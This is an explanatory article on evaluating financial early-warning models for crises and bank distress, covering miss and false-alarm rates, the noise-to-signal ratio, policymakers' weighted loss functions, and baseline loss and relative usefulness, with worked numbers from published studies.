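# Scoring early-warning models when misses cost more than false alarms: relative usefulness and baseline loss

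## Binary warnings, their two kinds of error, and why accuracy misleads

Relative usefulness is a score for models that warn of rare, damaging events. It compares the loss from a model's missed events and false alarms with the baseline loss, which is the loss from the best fixed policy available without a model. Economists developed the measure for financial crises, and most of the examples below come from that field, but it applies to any yes-or-no warning where one of the two kinds of error does more harm than the other.

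Central banks and bank supervisors now routinely use early-warning models. The older use is spotting weak banks, but *Predicting bank distress in Europe* (2025) also mentions using them to decide when to activate or release the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that authorities make banks build up in good times and let them draw on in bad ones. Research on the models grew quickly around the crisis of 2008. *A Systematic Review of Early Warning Systems in Finance* (Namaki, Eyvazloo and Ramtinnia, 2023) selected 616 journal articles published from 1976 to 2023, more than 90% of them after 2006.

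### From indicators to a warning

*Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017) describes an early-warning model as an estimate of how vulnerable a country or bank is and a threshold that turns the estimate into a signal. The estimate is usually a probability. The inputs can be almost any measurable indicators, such as credit growth, house prices or the current account. *Cassandra* (Kouris, Arranz Barquero and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for the European Central Bank's supervisors that uses only the text of financial news.

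Many of these models use logit regression to turn indicators into a probability. A logit model multiplies each indicator by a weight estimated from past data, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and converts z into a probability with the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Bussiere and Fratzscher (2002), in *Towards a New Early Warning System of Financial Crises*, fitted one to monthly data on currency crises in 20 emerging markets between 1993 and 2001. Its six indicators were overvaluation of the currency, growth in lending, short-term debt relative to foreign reserves, the current account, economic growth and a measure of financial contagion from other countries. The indicators' average values in the year before a crisis give a probability a little above 40%, and their averages in normal periods give about 7%. Bussiere and Fratzscher issued a warning when the probability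 exceeded 20%, so only the pre-crisis averages would trigger one.

Real months scatter widely around such averages, so the threshold (λ, the probability above which the model issues a warning) matters a good deal. Lowering it produces more correct warnings and more false alarms. *ASRI* (2026) proposes an index of systemic risk in cryptocurrency markets. With a threshold of 50, the index signalled in the 30 days before three of four crises, but it also produced 109 days of false alarms. With a threshold of 70, the false-alarm days fell to 7, but the index signalled before only two of the crises. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

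### What counts as an event

Few early-warning models predict the date of a crisis. Bussiere and Fratzscher thought it hard enough to predict whether one would happen at all, and asked only whether a crisis would begin within the next 12 months. Under this convention, an "event" is any observation followed by a crisis within the warning window, rather than the crisis itself, so a quiet month counts as an event if the currency collapses ten months later.

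The length of the window is a compromise. Economic fundamentals tend to worsen as a crisis approaches, so a short window makes prediction more reliable, but authorities need time to act. Some models of the same period used 24 months. The suitable length also depends on the frequency of the data. Wang and Zong (2020), in *Are Crises Predictable?*, consider a long run-up reasonable for monthly, quarterly or annual data used to guide slow-moving policy, but unsuitable for daily data used to guide investment.

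A naive two-way coding groups the crisis and its aftermath with tranquil periods, because they are not run-ups to a crisis. Bussiere and Fratzscher showed that this can obscure a warning sign. In their 20-country sample, economic growth averaged 5.95% in normal periods, 3.92% in the year before a crisis, and −0.47% during a crisis and the recovery from it. Pooling the normal and recovery periods gives average growth of 4.38%, which is less than half a percentage point above the pre-crisis figure, whereas the normal periods alone are two points above it. In a model fitted to the pooled data, slowing growth would be a weak warning sign only because growth falls further once the crisis begins. Bussiere and Fratzscher called this post-crisis bias and addressed it by giving recovery periods a third category. According to Sarlin and von Schweinitz, most researchers simply drop the crisis periods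 and sometimes a stretch afterwards.

Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, dropped more observations. Their quarterly data cover 15 European Union countries from 1976 to 2014, with 14 indicators and 15 systemic banking crises. The warning window runs from 12 to 5 quarters before a crisis, and the quarters in it count as events. For a crisis that began in the third quarter of 2008, these are the eight quarters from the third of 2005 to the second of 2007. Holopainen and Sarlin discarded the four quarters between this window and the crisis, the crisis itself, and the two years after it. They treated the remaining quarters outside the window as non-events. The evaluation therefore ignores whether a model signals in the last year before a crisis, when a warning might come too late to be of use.

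### The two-by-two table

When each observation is either an event or not, and each forecast is either a warning or not, there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for the logit model, one of twelve methods that Holopainen and Sarlin compared on these data.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 75 hits | 99 false alarms | 174 |
| **No warning** | 18 misses | 960 correct silences | 978 |
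| **Total** | 93 | 1,059 | 1,152 |

Each event is a country-quarter, and one crisis can supply up to eight of them. The 93 events therefore come from at most 15 crises, so the evidence is thinner than a sample of 1,152 suggests.

Four proportions from this table recur throughout the subject. The base rate, P1, is the share of all observations that are events, here 93 of 1,152, or 8.1%. P2 is the share that are not events, here 91.9%. The miss rate, T1, is misses as a share of events, here 18 of 93, or 19.4%. The false-alarm rate, T2, is false alarms as a share of non-events, here 99 of 1,059, or 9.3%.

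T2, the false-alarm rate, is the share of non-events that the model wrongly flagged, which is 9.3% here. The share of warnings that were false is much higher, at 57% (99 of 174). Non-events outnumber events by more than eleven to one in these data, so even a low error rate among non-events produces more false warnings than correct ones. People who receive the warnings will notice the 57% and may conclude that the model is poor, even though it flagged four-fifths of the quarters it was supposed to flag.

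All these counts are out-of-sample, meaning that Holopainen and Sarlin tested the model on observations they had not used to fit it. In-sample results, which come from the same data used to set the weights and the threshold, nearly always look better because the fit captures accidents of the data as well as real patterns. Holopainen and Sarlin used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the observations at random into ten parts of about equal size, estimated the model on nine of them, and chose the threshold that worked best on those nine, counting a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. They then applied the weights and threshold to the tenth part. They repeated this until each part had been held out once, and the table adds up the ten sets of results.

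They acknowledge that the random split makes the test easier than real forecasting, because neighbouring quarters in the same country resemble each other and some end up in the fitting data while others end up in the test data. They therefore also re-estimated every model each quarter using only past data.

A threshold can miss its intended false-alert rate on new data even when researchers choose and test it on separate data. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) reports a test on individual securities in which the researchers chose thresholds on one set of data and applied them unchanged to another. Thresholds meant to produce 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts per security per year produced 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64. These discrepancies are modest and run in both directions.

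Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability turn out to be events. A model can separate dangerous quarters from safe ones very well without being calibrated. Holopainen and Sarlin's outputs, for example, are not calibrated, because they converted each method's probabilities into percentiles to put all the methods on one scale. An output of 0.80 then means "higher than 80% of the outputs in the fitting data", not an 80% chance of a crisis. Percentiles average about one half on the data that define them, whereas calibrated probabilities for these countries would average about 8%, the base rate. The conversion hardly affects the two-by-two table, because it keeps the order of the observations and the threshold moves with the scale. It matters a great deal, however, when a threshold is set in advance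 by reasoning about probabilities.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of quarters in the table that are classified correctly, ranks the logit model below a policy of never warning, which gives notice of no crises. The logit model was right in 75 + 960 = 1,035 of 1,152 quarters, or 89.8%. Never warning is right in all 1,059 non-events, or 91.9% of all quarters.

The same problem appears in other datasets. Bussiere and Fratzscher cited as a point in their model's favour that it classified 84.1% of observations correctly, more than any of the four earlier models they compared it with. That is 1,304 of 1,550 country-months. But their sample also contained 1,304 non-events, so never warning would have scored the same 84.1%, even though it would have missed all 246 months that preceded a crisis and their model correctly flagged 164 of them. The four earlier models, two from the International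 Monetary Fund and two from investment banks, all score below never warning on their own data. The Credit Suisse First Boston model was right 75.3% of the time, but only 72 of its 2,652 observations were events, so never warning would have been right 97.3% of the time.

Compared with never warning, each hit adds one correct answer and each false alarm removes one. A model is therefore more accurate than never warning only if more than half of its warnings are correct. Bussiere and Fratzscher's model had 164 hits and 164 false alarms, so its accuracy was the same. The logit model on the European data had 75 hits and 99 false alarms, so it got 24 fewer quarters right than never warning would have.

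Accuracy implicitly treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. When events are rare, this favours models that seldom issue warnings. A higher threshold would probably have improved the logit model's accuracy by removing more false alarms than hits, but the model would then have missed more of the run-ups to banking crises. That result is acceptable if the two errors are equally bad, but few people who build these models think they are.

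### Why a miss may cost more

Bussiere and Fratzscher gave two reasons for worrying less about false alarms. First, the cost of a false alarm is the cost of the precautions it prompts, while a missed crisis can bring lost output, unemployment and poverty that earlier action might have reduced. Second, some warnings that the table counts as false alarms are not really mistakes. The economy may have been as fragile as the model indicated, and government action may have prevented the crisis.

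The harm from a false alarm depends on what the authority does with the warning. Holopainen and Sarlin assumed that a signal would lead the authority to open an internal investigation, and they saw serious harm from a false alarm only if the authority announced it to the public. A public statement that a country's banks are in danger could itself do damage.

Ireland, one of the 15 countries in their data, shows how much more a missed crisis can cost than a false alarm. Its banking crisis broke in 2008, and in November 2010 the government applied for outside assistance. The crisis ranked among the most expensive in any advanced economy since the 1970s, counting lost output, the direct cost to the state and the rise in public debt up to 2011. Suppose a model had issued a false warning in 2006. If the central bank had only investigated, the cost would have been some months of staff time. If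 it had also made banks hold more capital, the cost would have included any resulting cut in lending. Behn, Forletta and Reghezza, in *Buying insurance at low economic cost*, found no statistically significant change in the average bank's lending to firms after euro area authorities raised capital buffers following the pandemic. But they did not study boom years like 2006, when a higher requirement might have reduced lending more. A correct warning would have saved only the part of the crisis's cost that earlier action could have prevented, which nobody can measure precisely. Even a small fraction of the total, though, would far exceed the cost of an investigation that found nothing.

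## The weighted loss: putting a price on each error

A model's score reflects the judgement that misses are worse than false alarms only if it includes a weight for each type of error. The first criterion that economists used for early-warning indicators had no such weights, and it could favour indicators that missed most crises.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart introduced this criterion in 1998 as part of the signalling approach, in which a single indicator triggers a warning whenever it passes a threshold. The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate:

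noise-to-signal ratio = T2 / (1 − T1)

If an indicator gives warnings at random, it flags the same share of events as of non-events, so its ratio is 1. A lower ratio is better. Holopainen and Sarlin's logit model has a false-alarm rate of 9.3% and a hit rate of 80.6%, so its ratio is 0.12. Researchers who used this criterion chose the threshold that minimized an indicator's ratio.

The results in Alessi and Detken (2009), *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, show what can go wrong. They tested 89 indicators on quarterly data from 18 advanced economies. An event was a quarter followed within six quarters by the start of a costly boom in asset prices. A boom counted as costly if economic growth over the following three years was at least three percentage points below potential. Two of the best indicators were the global "gaps" for M1, a narrow measure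 of money that is mostly cash and current accounts, and for credit to the private sector. Each gap measures how far the ratio to GDP is above its slow-moving trend, averaged across countries.

| Indicator | Hit rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global M1 gap | 38% | 62% | 6% | 0.16 |
| Global credit gap | 82% | 18% | 32% | 0.39 |

The M1 gap has a much better ratio, although it gave no warning in 62% of the quarters that called for one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the M1 figures come from a threshold suited to a policymaker who particularly dislikes false alarms. But a lower threshold, with a hit rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, still gives the M1 gap a ratio of 0.25. Another indicator used only the movements in global M1 that the business cycle and asset prices did not explain. It missed 91% of the event quarters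 and gave false alarms in 1% of the others, yet its ratio, about 0.11 on these rounded figures, would be better than that of either gap.

Some algebra explains these rankings. The share of warnings that are correct depends on the base rate and the noise-to-signal ratio, and on nothing else:

correct share of warnings = P1(1 − T1) / [P1(1 − T1) + P2·T2] = 1 / [1 + (P2/P1) × ratio]

For the logit model this gives 1 / (1 + 11.4 × 0.116), or 43%, which matches its 75 hits among 174 warnings. Within one dataset P2/P1 is fixed, so the threshold with the lowest ratio is the one with the highest share of correct warnings, however many events it misses. An indicator that warned only once in thirty years would have a perfect ratio of 0 if that warning was correct.

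*Predicting Distress in European Banks* (Betz, Oprică and colleagues, 2013) traces this objection to Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, who showed that when crises are rare and expensive, minimising the ratio can lead to many missed crises. Alessi and Detken added that the usual test of a good indicator, a ratio below 1, is too easy to pass. An indicator can pass with error rates that no policymaker would accept, or with so little information that ignoring the indicator would do almost no harm.

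Alessi, Detken and Oprică (2016) went further in *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*, partly blaming basic measures like the noise-to-signal ratio for economists' scepticism about early-warning models. The ratio is still used, though usually alongside other measures. In *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises*, O'Brien and Wosser selected indicators for the Central Bank of Ireland using the ratio, a weighted version of it, and a measure that accounts for policymakers' preferences.

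### Charging for every warning

In *Monitoring Banking Sector Fragility*, Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2000) let decision-makers tailor a warning system to how they weigh missed crises against false alarms. They used a logit model of banking crises, which they suggested as a preliminary screen. According to Betz and colleagues, the paper's loss function includes the cost of preventive action, the relative importance of the two errors, and the base rate.

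A loss with these ingredients can be built as follows. Let c be the cost of acting on a warning, and d the extra damage done by a crisis that catches the authorities unprepared. The average loss per observation is c times the share of observations with a warning, plus d times the share that are misses:

loss = c·[P1(1 − T1) + P2·T2] + d·P1·T1

Bussière and Fratzscher (2008), in *Low probability, high impact*, also penalized every warning. According to Alessi and Detken, the policymaker in that paper dislikes both missing a crisis and receiving a signal, whether or not the signal is correct. If misses and warnings are measured as shares of all observations and weighted by w and 1 − w, the formula is the one above with d = w and c = 1 − w.

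It may seem odd to charge for a correct warning. The reason is that precautions cost something whether or not a crisis was really on its way. Banks that have to hold more capital bear the expense in either case. The charge also makes less difference than one might expect, as collecting the terms shows:

loss = c·P1 + (d − c)·P1·T1 + c·P2·T2

The first term, c·P1, is the cost of acting before every crisis. It would remain even with a perfect model, and the choice of threshold doesn't change it. The rest is a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, in which a miss costs d − c because authorities who miss a crisis save the cost of acting.

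Suppose an unexpected crisis costs five times as much as acting on a warning. For the logit model, 174 warnings at 1 each and 18 misses at 5 each add up to 264. The rearranged formula also gives 264, made up of 93 for acting before all the events, 72 for the misses at 4 each, and 99 for the false alarms. So a policymaker who assigns a cost of 1 to every warning and 5 to every miss will choose the same models and thresholds as one who assigns 1 to a false alarm, 4 to a miss and 0 to a hit.

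In Bussière and Fratzscher's scheme, written as above, a published weight of w = 0.8 means a cost ratio of 3 to 1 for choosing the threshold, not 4 to 1. A hit also costs 0.2, so a miss is only 0.6 worse than a hit, which is three times the 0.2 cost of a false alarm. If w is one half or lower, acting costs at least as much as the damage it might avert, so a warning system is pointless.

### Pricing rates and pricing single errors

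Later economists dropped the charge for correct warnings, but they disagreed about how to count the errors. Alessi and Detken put their weights on the two error rates:

L = θ·T1 + (1 − θ)·T2

The rate preference θ lies between 0 and 1. A policymaker with θ = 0.5 would accept a one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate in return for an equal fall in the miss rate.

Alessi and Detken thought that most central bankers had a θ below 0.5. A central bank that misses a boom can still soften the bust with low interest rates and emergency lending, whereas one that ends a boom because of a false alarm will face public anger. Even a correct warning may bring criticism, since nobody sees the crash that would otherwise have happened. They acknowledged that the financial crisis, then under way, might have raised the average θ.

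Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, multiplied each error rate by the share of observations to which it applies:

L(μ) = μ·P1·T1 + (1 − μ)·P2·T2

The formula looks more complicated than Alessi and Detken's, but it describes a simpler calculation. In the product P1·T1, the number of events cancels and leaves misses divided by the number of all observations (N). The same happens with false alarms, so

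L(μ) = [μ × misses + (1 − μ) × false alarms] / N

Each miss costs μ and each false alarm costs 1 − μ, however many events and non-events there are. (A sentence in Sarlin and von Schweinitz gives these two weights the wrong way round. Their formulas and table have them right.)

A weight of 0.8 on misses has very different effects in the two formulas. With μ = 0.8, the logit model's 18 misses and 99 false alarms give a loss of (14.4 + 19.8) / 1,152, or 0.030, and the misses account for 42% of it. With θ = 0.8, the loss is 0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.093, or 0.174, and the misses account for 89%. These percentages can be compared across the formulas, although the sizes of the losses cannot. The percentages differ because one percentage point of the miss rate is about 0.9 of a quarter in these data, while one percentage point of the false-alarm rate is about 10.6 quarters. Giving the two rates equal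 weight therefore treats one miss as equivalent to about eleven false alarms.

### Converting one weight into the other

The two formulas express the same preference when the weight on T1 stands in the same proportion to the weight on T2 in both:

θ / (1 − θ) = μ·P1 / [(1 − μ)·P2]

Solving for θ gives

θ = μ·P1 / [μ·P1 + (1 − μ)·P2]

Sarlin and von Schweinitz showed that with this value of θ, Alessi and Detken's loss equals Sarlin's loss divided by μ·P1 + (1 − μ)·P2. That divisor depends only on the preference and the base rate, so it is the same for every model and threshold. A policymaker who converts μ to θ correctly will therefore make the same choices with either formula.

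In the European data the base rate is 8.07%. For μ = 0.8, the weight on the miss rate is 0.8 × 0.0807 = 0.0646 and the weight on the false-alarm rate is 0.2 × 0.9193 = 0.1839. The first is 26% of their sum, so θ is 0.26. For θ to be 0.5, the two weights must be equal. This happens when μ = P2, or about 0.92, and one miss then counts as much as 11.4 false alarms.

| False alarms that cost as much as one miss | μ | θ at a base rate of 8.07% |
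|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 7.6 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 11.4 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 46 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A policymaker who would accept up to four false alarms to avoid one miss has μ = 0.8 and, with these data, θ = 0.26. The same preference therefore looks like a strong aversion to misses when expressed as μ, but to false alarms when expressed as θ. Alessi and Detken's typical central banker, with a θ of perhaps 0.4, would seem to mind false alarms more than misses, yet with these data would accept more than seven false alarms to avoid one miss.

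The conversion also resolves an apparent contradiction between two findings. Alessi and Detken concluded that their indicators were useful to policymakers with fairly balanced preferences, but offered little gain over ignoring them when θ was 0.2, 0.3 or 0.8. Betz and colleagues concluded that their model is useful only to a policymaker who is "substantially more concerned" about missing bank distress than about false alarms.

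Betz and colleagues used Sarlin's loss. *Predicting Distress (and Identifying Interdependencies) among European Banks* (Peltonen, Betz and colleagues, 2013) reports the model's results at each value of μ, from a test on 5,630 bank-quarters between 2007 and 2011. In 605 of these (10.7%), the bank got into distress within the next eight quarters. The model's relative usefulness, the share of the baseline loss that it removed, was 2% at μ = 0.6, 12% at 0.7, 23% at 0.8 and 37% at 0.9. At this sample's base rate, those values of μ correspond to a θ of about 0.15, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.52. The model was most useful to a policymaker whom Alessi and Detken would have called balanced, so the two studies agree.

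Sarlin and von Schweinitz observe that researchers usually focus on values of θ near 0.5 and often set μ near P2, which are the same choice under the conversion.

Whether the M1 gap is better than the credit gap depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If both kept the same error rates on the European data, the credit gap would catch about 41 more of the event quarters and give about 275 more false alarms, or 6.7 extra false alarms for each extra hit. The credit gap is therefore better for anyone who considers a miss more than 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and the M1 gap is better for everyone else. Holopainen and Sarlin's μ of 0.8 treats a miss as four times as bad, so the M1 gap would be the better choice there, despite missing 62% of the events. The noise-to-signal ratio can therefore favour the right indicator, but its defect is that it favours the same one however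 much a miss matters.

### Should the base rate enter the loss?

The two losses lead to the same choices after conversion, so the dispute between their inventors is about which weight a policymaker should hold constant when the base rate changes.

The argument for Sarlin's version assumes that each error has its own cost. A false alarm sets off one unnecessary investigation, and a miss leaves one country or bank unprepared. If the policymaker cares about the total cost, the number of errors of each kind matters. Error rates alone do not give that number, because a false-alarm rate of 10% means ten false alarms in a hundred calm quarters and a hundred in a thousand. The base rate therefore has to enter through either the formula or the choice of θ.

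Someone who keeps θ fixed across samples therefore changes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, without intending to. With θ = 0.5, a miss counts as much as P2/P1 false alarms. This ratio is 4 if events make up 20% of the sample, 11 in the European country data, and 36 in the Credit Suisse First Boston sample, where events were much rarer.

The relative weight of the two errors can shift within a single project. Peltonen and colleagues report that events made up 7% of their whole sample but 11% of the test period. A fixed θ of 0.5 would count a missed event as much as about 13 false alarms over the whole sample, but only about 8 in the test period, which included the worst of the banking crisis. There is no obvious reason why missing a failing bank should matter less in those years. Sarlin and von Schweinitz conclude that researchers who re-estimate a model as new data arrive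 should let θ vary with the base rate.

Alessi and Detken (2014) replied in a comment also titled *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*. They argued that Sarlin's approach is not robust to small changes in the preference parameter and is not easy to use for policy, and recommended keeping the simpler loss.

The conversion lets us test the complaint about robustness. At a base rate of 8.07%, raising μ from 0.50 to 0.55 raises θ by less than 0.02. Raising μ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises θ from 0.44 to 0.63, an increase about eleven times as large. People who worry about rare disasters use high values of μ, where small changes in μ have large effects on θ.

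The bank data show those effects. When Peltonen and colleagues raised μ from 0.8 to 0.9, misses fell from 362 to 269, while false alarms rose from 414 to 746 and total warnings from 657 to 1,082. An official might well be unsure which value better describes their preference, but choosing 0.9 instead of 0.8 would increase the number of banks under investigation by more than half.

But these small steps can greatly change the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. Going from μ = 0.90 to 0.95 raises the weight of a miss from 9 false alarms to 19, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 raises it from 1 to 1.2. The two losses behave identically for equal percentage changes in this weight, because θ/(1 − θ) is always μ/(1 − μ) multiplied by the same number, P1/P2. If the weight of a miss goes up by 10%, both ratios go up by 10%.

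The sensitivity comes from converting the relative weight of a miss, which can be any positive number, to a scale from 0 to 1. Alessi and Detken's own scale has the same problem near its ends, where raising θ from 0.90 to 0.95 would make one miss count as much as more than 200 false alarms, up from about 100. An official can avoid the problem on both scales by stating how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The complaint is therefore a good reason to be careful about expressing preferences through μ, but a weak argument for leaving out the base rate.

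The complaint about ease of use is stronger. θ can be chosen without knowing how common events are, and the values that matter lie near the middle of its scale. Much of the μ scale is useless when events are rare. In the bank data, the model gave no warnings for μ up to 0.3 and removed none of the baseline loss until μ reached 0.6. But an official who picks θ = 0.5 because it sounds neutral has agreed, possibly without ever realizing it, to accept eleven false alarms to avoid one miss.

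One weakness of Sarlin's premise is that a single error in the data rarely corresponds to a single harmful event. A model that flags six of the eight event quarters before a crisis has two misses, but it has still warned the authorities. Alessi and Detken's credit gap flagged 82% of the event quarters, yet it gave at least one signal for 95% of the costly booms, either in the six quarters before the boom or in its first three. The weight on a missed quarter is therefore an accounting device, and its proper size depends on how long a window the researcher has chosen.

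Suppose that missing a crisis altogether is as bad as 32 quarters of false alarms. With an eight-quarter window, each missed quarter should count as much as 4 quarters of false alarms, so μ is 0.8. If the researcher shortens the window to four quarters and drops the other four from the sample, each missed quarter must count as much as 8 quarters of false alarms to keep the total at 32, so μ has to rise to 0.89. θ stays at 0.26, because there are half as many event quarters and each counts twice as much relative to a false alarm.

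Which weight to hold constant therefore depends on why the base rate differs. If crises have become more frequent, or the model is being applied to a region where they are, each error does as much harm as before and μ should stay fixed. If only the length of the window has changed, θ should stay fixed and μ should change. Policymakers face the first situation from year to year, which favours Sarlin's version for practical use. The second arises when someone compares published studies with different windows, because an error preference of 0.8 does not describe the same attitude to crises in each.

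### When some observations matter more

If a loss function assigns a cost to each error, that cost need not be the same for every miss. A banking crisis in Germany would do more harm to Europe than one in Malta. Sarlin therefore let each observation have its own weight, based on its importance to the policymaker. In a study of countries, the size of the economy is a natural choice for this weight.

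Betz and colleagues were the first to apply this to individual banks. They note that a bank's position in the network of financial links would be one way to measure its importance, but they used the simpler measure of its size. Each observation j gets a weight wj, and sums of weights take the place of counts in the error rates:

weighted T1 = (sum of wj over missed events) / (sum of wj over all events)

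weighted T2 = (sum of wj over false alarms) / (sum of wj over all non-events)

If a model misses one of two distressed banks, the ordinary miss rate is 50%. If the missed bank has assets of €900 billion and the other €100 billion, the miss rate weighted by assets is 90%. The base rate needs weighting too, so that the total loss remains a sum of losses from individual errors. P1 then becomes the events' share of the total weight.

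Weighting by size changed the assessment of the bank model a good deal. Peltonen and colleagues report the relative usefulness figures below for the 2007 to 2011 test.

| μ | Every bank counts equally | Banks weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 16% |

Weighting by bank size makes the model look almost three times as useful to a policymaker with μ = 0.7, but less than half as useful to one with μ = 0.9. Most of this reversal probably comes from the weighted base rate. At μ = 0.7, the model's weighted absolute usefulness was 0.06, which is 32% of a baseline loss of about 0.19. If that baseline is the loss from never warning, μ·P1, then events carried about 27% of the total weight despite being only 11% of the observations, which means the banks heading for distress were larger than average.

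At μ = 0.9, that extra weight gives a policy of always warning about every bank a fairly low loss of 0.1 × 0.73, or 0.07, compared with 0.24 for never warning. A policymaker with those preferences already has a good policy without a model, which leaves less for the model to improve. When every bank counts equally, always warning gives a loss of 0.09 and never warning gives 0.10. Neither policy is very good, which leaves the model more to improve.

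Weighting by size brings the score closer to what a supervisor cares about, but the result can then depend on a few very large banks. Whether the model flagged those banks in one crisis is weak evidence of how well it would do in the next.

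## Baseline loss: the best guess without a model

At μ = 0.8 the logit model's loss on the European data is 0.030. Whether that is good depends on the loss the authorities would have had without the model. To work that out, we can consider an official who knows only how common events are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. This official cannot tell a dangerous quarter from a safe one, so has no reason to treat any two quarters differently.

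### The cheaper of two fixed policies

If the official never warns, every event is a miss and there are no false alarms. T1 is 1, T2 is 0, and the weighted loss shrinks to μ·P1. If the official always warns, T1 is 0, T2 is 1, and the loss is (1 − μ)·P2. The baseline loss is the smaller of the two:

baseline loss = min[μ·P1, (1 − μ)·P2]

Multiplying the loss by the number of observations makes it easier to read, because each miss then adds μ to the loss and each false alarm adds 1 − μ. The European data have 93 events and 1,059 non-events. With μ = 0.8, never warning gives a loss of 0.8 × 93 = 74.4, and always warning gives a loss of 0.2 × 1,059 = 211.8, so the official would never warn. The logit model, with 18 misses and 99 false alarms, had a loss of 34.2.

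Warning at random doesn't beat the baseline on average. If the official warns in a randomly chosen share q of quarters, the expected loss is (1 − q)·μ·P1 + q·(1 − μ)·P2, which always lies between the losses of the two fixed policies. A model can therefore beat the baseline only by luck or by having some information about which quarters are dangerous.

Since the baseline is the cheaper policy, a useful model has to beat both. Its gains over them are

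gain over never warning = [μ × hits − (1 − μ) × false alarms] / N

gain over always warning = [(1 − μ) × correct silences − μ × misses] / N

and absolute usefulness, the baseline loss minus the model's loss, is the smaller gain. For the logit model the first is 60 − 19.8 = 40.2 units and the second is 192 − 14.4 = 177.6.

These formulas also give the range of preferences for which a particular set of warnings is useful. The logit model produced 75 hits and 99 false alarms, so acting on its warnings is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. It correctly gave no warning in 960 cases and wrongly gave none in 18, so relying on the absence of a warning is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 53 times as bad as a false alarm. Outside that range (μ from about 0.57 to 0.98), an official would do better to ignore the model, or at least to change its threshold.

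### Where the choice flips and the baseline peaks

Never warning and always warning give the same loss when μ·P1 = (1 − μ)·P2. Replacing P2 with 1 − P1 reduces this to P1 = 1 − μ. For an official with μ = 0.8, never warning therefore gives the lower loss if events make up less than 20% of observations, and always warning does if they make up more. At 20% the losses are equal because there are four non-events for each event and a miss is weighted four times as heavily as a false alarm.

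With the base rate fixed, the best guess switches at μ = P2, which is 0.919 in the European data. The baseline loss rises as μ·P1 up to that point, where it peaks at P1·P2, and then falls as (1 − μ)·P2.

| μ | Never warning | Always warning | Baseline loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18.6 | 847.2 | 18.6 |
| 0.50 | 46.5 | 529.5 | 46.5 |
| 0.80 | 74.4 | 211.8 | 74.4 |
| 0.919 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
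| 0.95 | 88.4 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| 0.99 | 92.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

No model can remove more than the baseline loss, so a model can help most when that loss is near its peak. Someone with μ = 0.20 will hardly ever want a warning. Someone with μ = 0.99 will warn all the time, so even a perfect model could only remove their false alarms, each of which adds a hundredth of a unit of loss.

A weak model also beats the baseline most easily at the peak. With μ = P2, the model's loss is P1·P2·(T1 + T2), so any model whose hit rate is higher than its false-alarm rate beats both fixed policies. At other values of μ, it needs a wider gap between the two rates. Holopainen and Sarlin point out that μ = 0.9193 can give the largest usefulness on their data. They retested their single indicators at that preference, and most did much better than at 0.8. Since researchers often set μ near P2, many published scores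 are calculated at the preference most favorable to the models.

Rönnqvist and Sarlin (2016), in *Bank distress in the news*, give an example of a model that helps only near the peak. Their neural network uses Reuters articles that mention any of 101 large European banks to estimate, sentence by sentence, how likely the bank is to be in distress around that time. It signals when the average estimate over a bank's sentences passes a threshold. The stricter of their tests used banks that were not in the training data. It had 68 events and 516 non-events, so P2 was 0.88.

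| μ | Misses | False alarms | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 65 | 4 | −0.3% |
| 0.80 | 53 | 44 | 4.8% |
| 0.875 | 38 | 142 | 12.3% |
| 0.90 | 31 | 208 | 8.1% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 477 | −7.5% |

These scores are averages over repeated splits of the data, and they vary between splits with standard deviations of up to 17 percentage points. The exact position of the peak is therefore uncertain, but it is near the position given by the formula.

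The model in the last row misses only 4 of 68 events, but it scores below zero because it does worse than the best guess without a model. At μ = 0.95, that guess is to warn about every bank, which misses no events. The model differed from that policy only in about 42 cases where it issued no warning, and 4 of those were misses. A miss counts as much as 19 false alarms at this preference, so the 4 misses added as much loss as 76 false alarms, while the model avoided only about 38.

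A score without a baseline would not show this. Rönnqvist and Sarlin also report the F-score, a common measure in text analysis that combines the hit rate with the share of warnings that are correct, and they give the hit rate more weight as μ rises. The F-score peaks at 0.90 in the same row where usefulness is lowest. Warning about every bank would have scored 0.98 by the same formula.

Rönnqvist and Sarlin describe usefulness as the gain over always choosing the majority class, the more common of the two outcomes. When events are rare, this is correct only until μ is high enough that the baseline switches from never warning to always warning. At μ = 0.9, "no event" is still the more common outcome in their data, but the baseline is to always warn, because that gives a loss of 51.6, compared with 61.2 for never warning.

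### A baseline without the base rate

Alessi and Detken use the same two policies, but their loss puts its weights on the error rates. Never warning has a miss rate of 1 and costs θ. Always warning has a false-alarm rate of 1 and costs 1 − θ. Their baseline is therefore

baseline loss = min[θ, 1 − θ]

which flips at θ = 0.5 and peaks there at a height of 0.5, however common events are. A central banker can always achieve this loss, they note, by disregarding the indicator.

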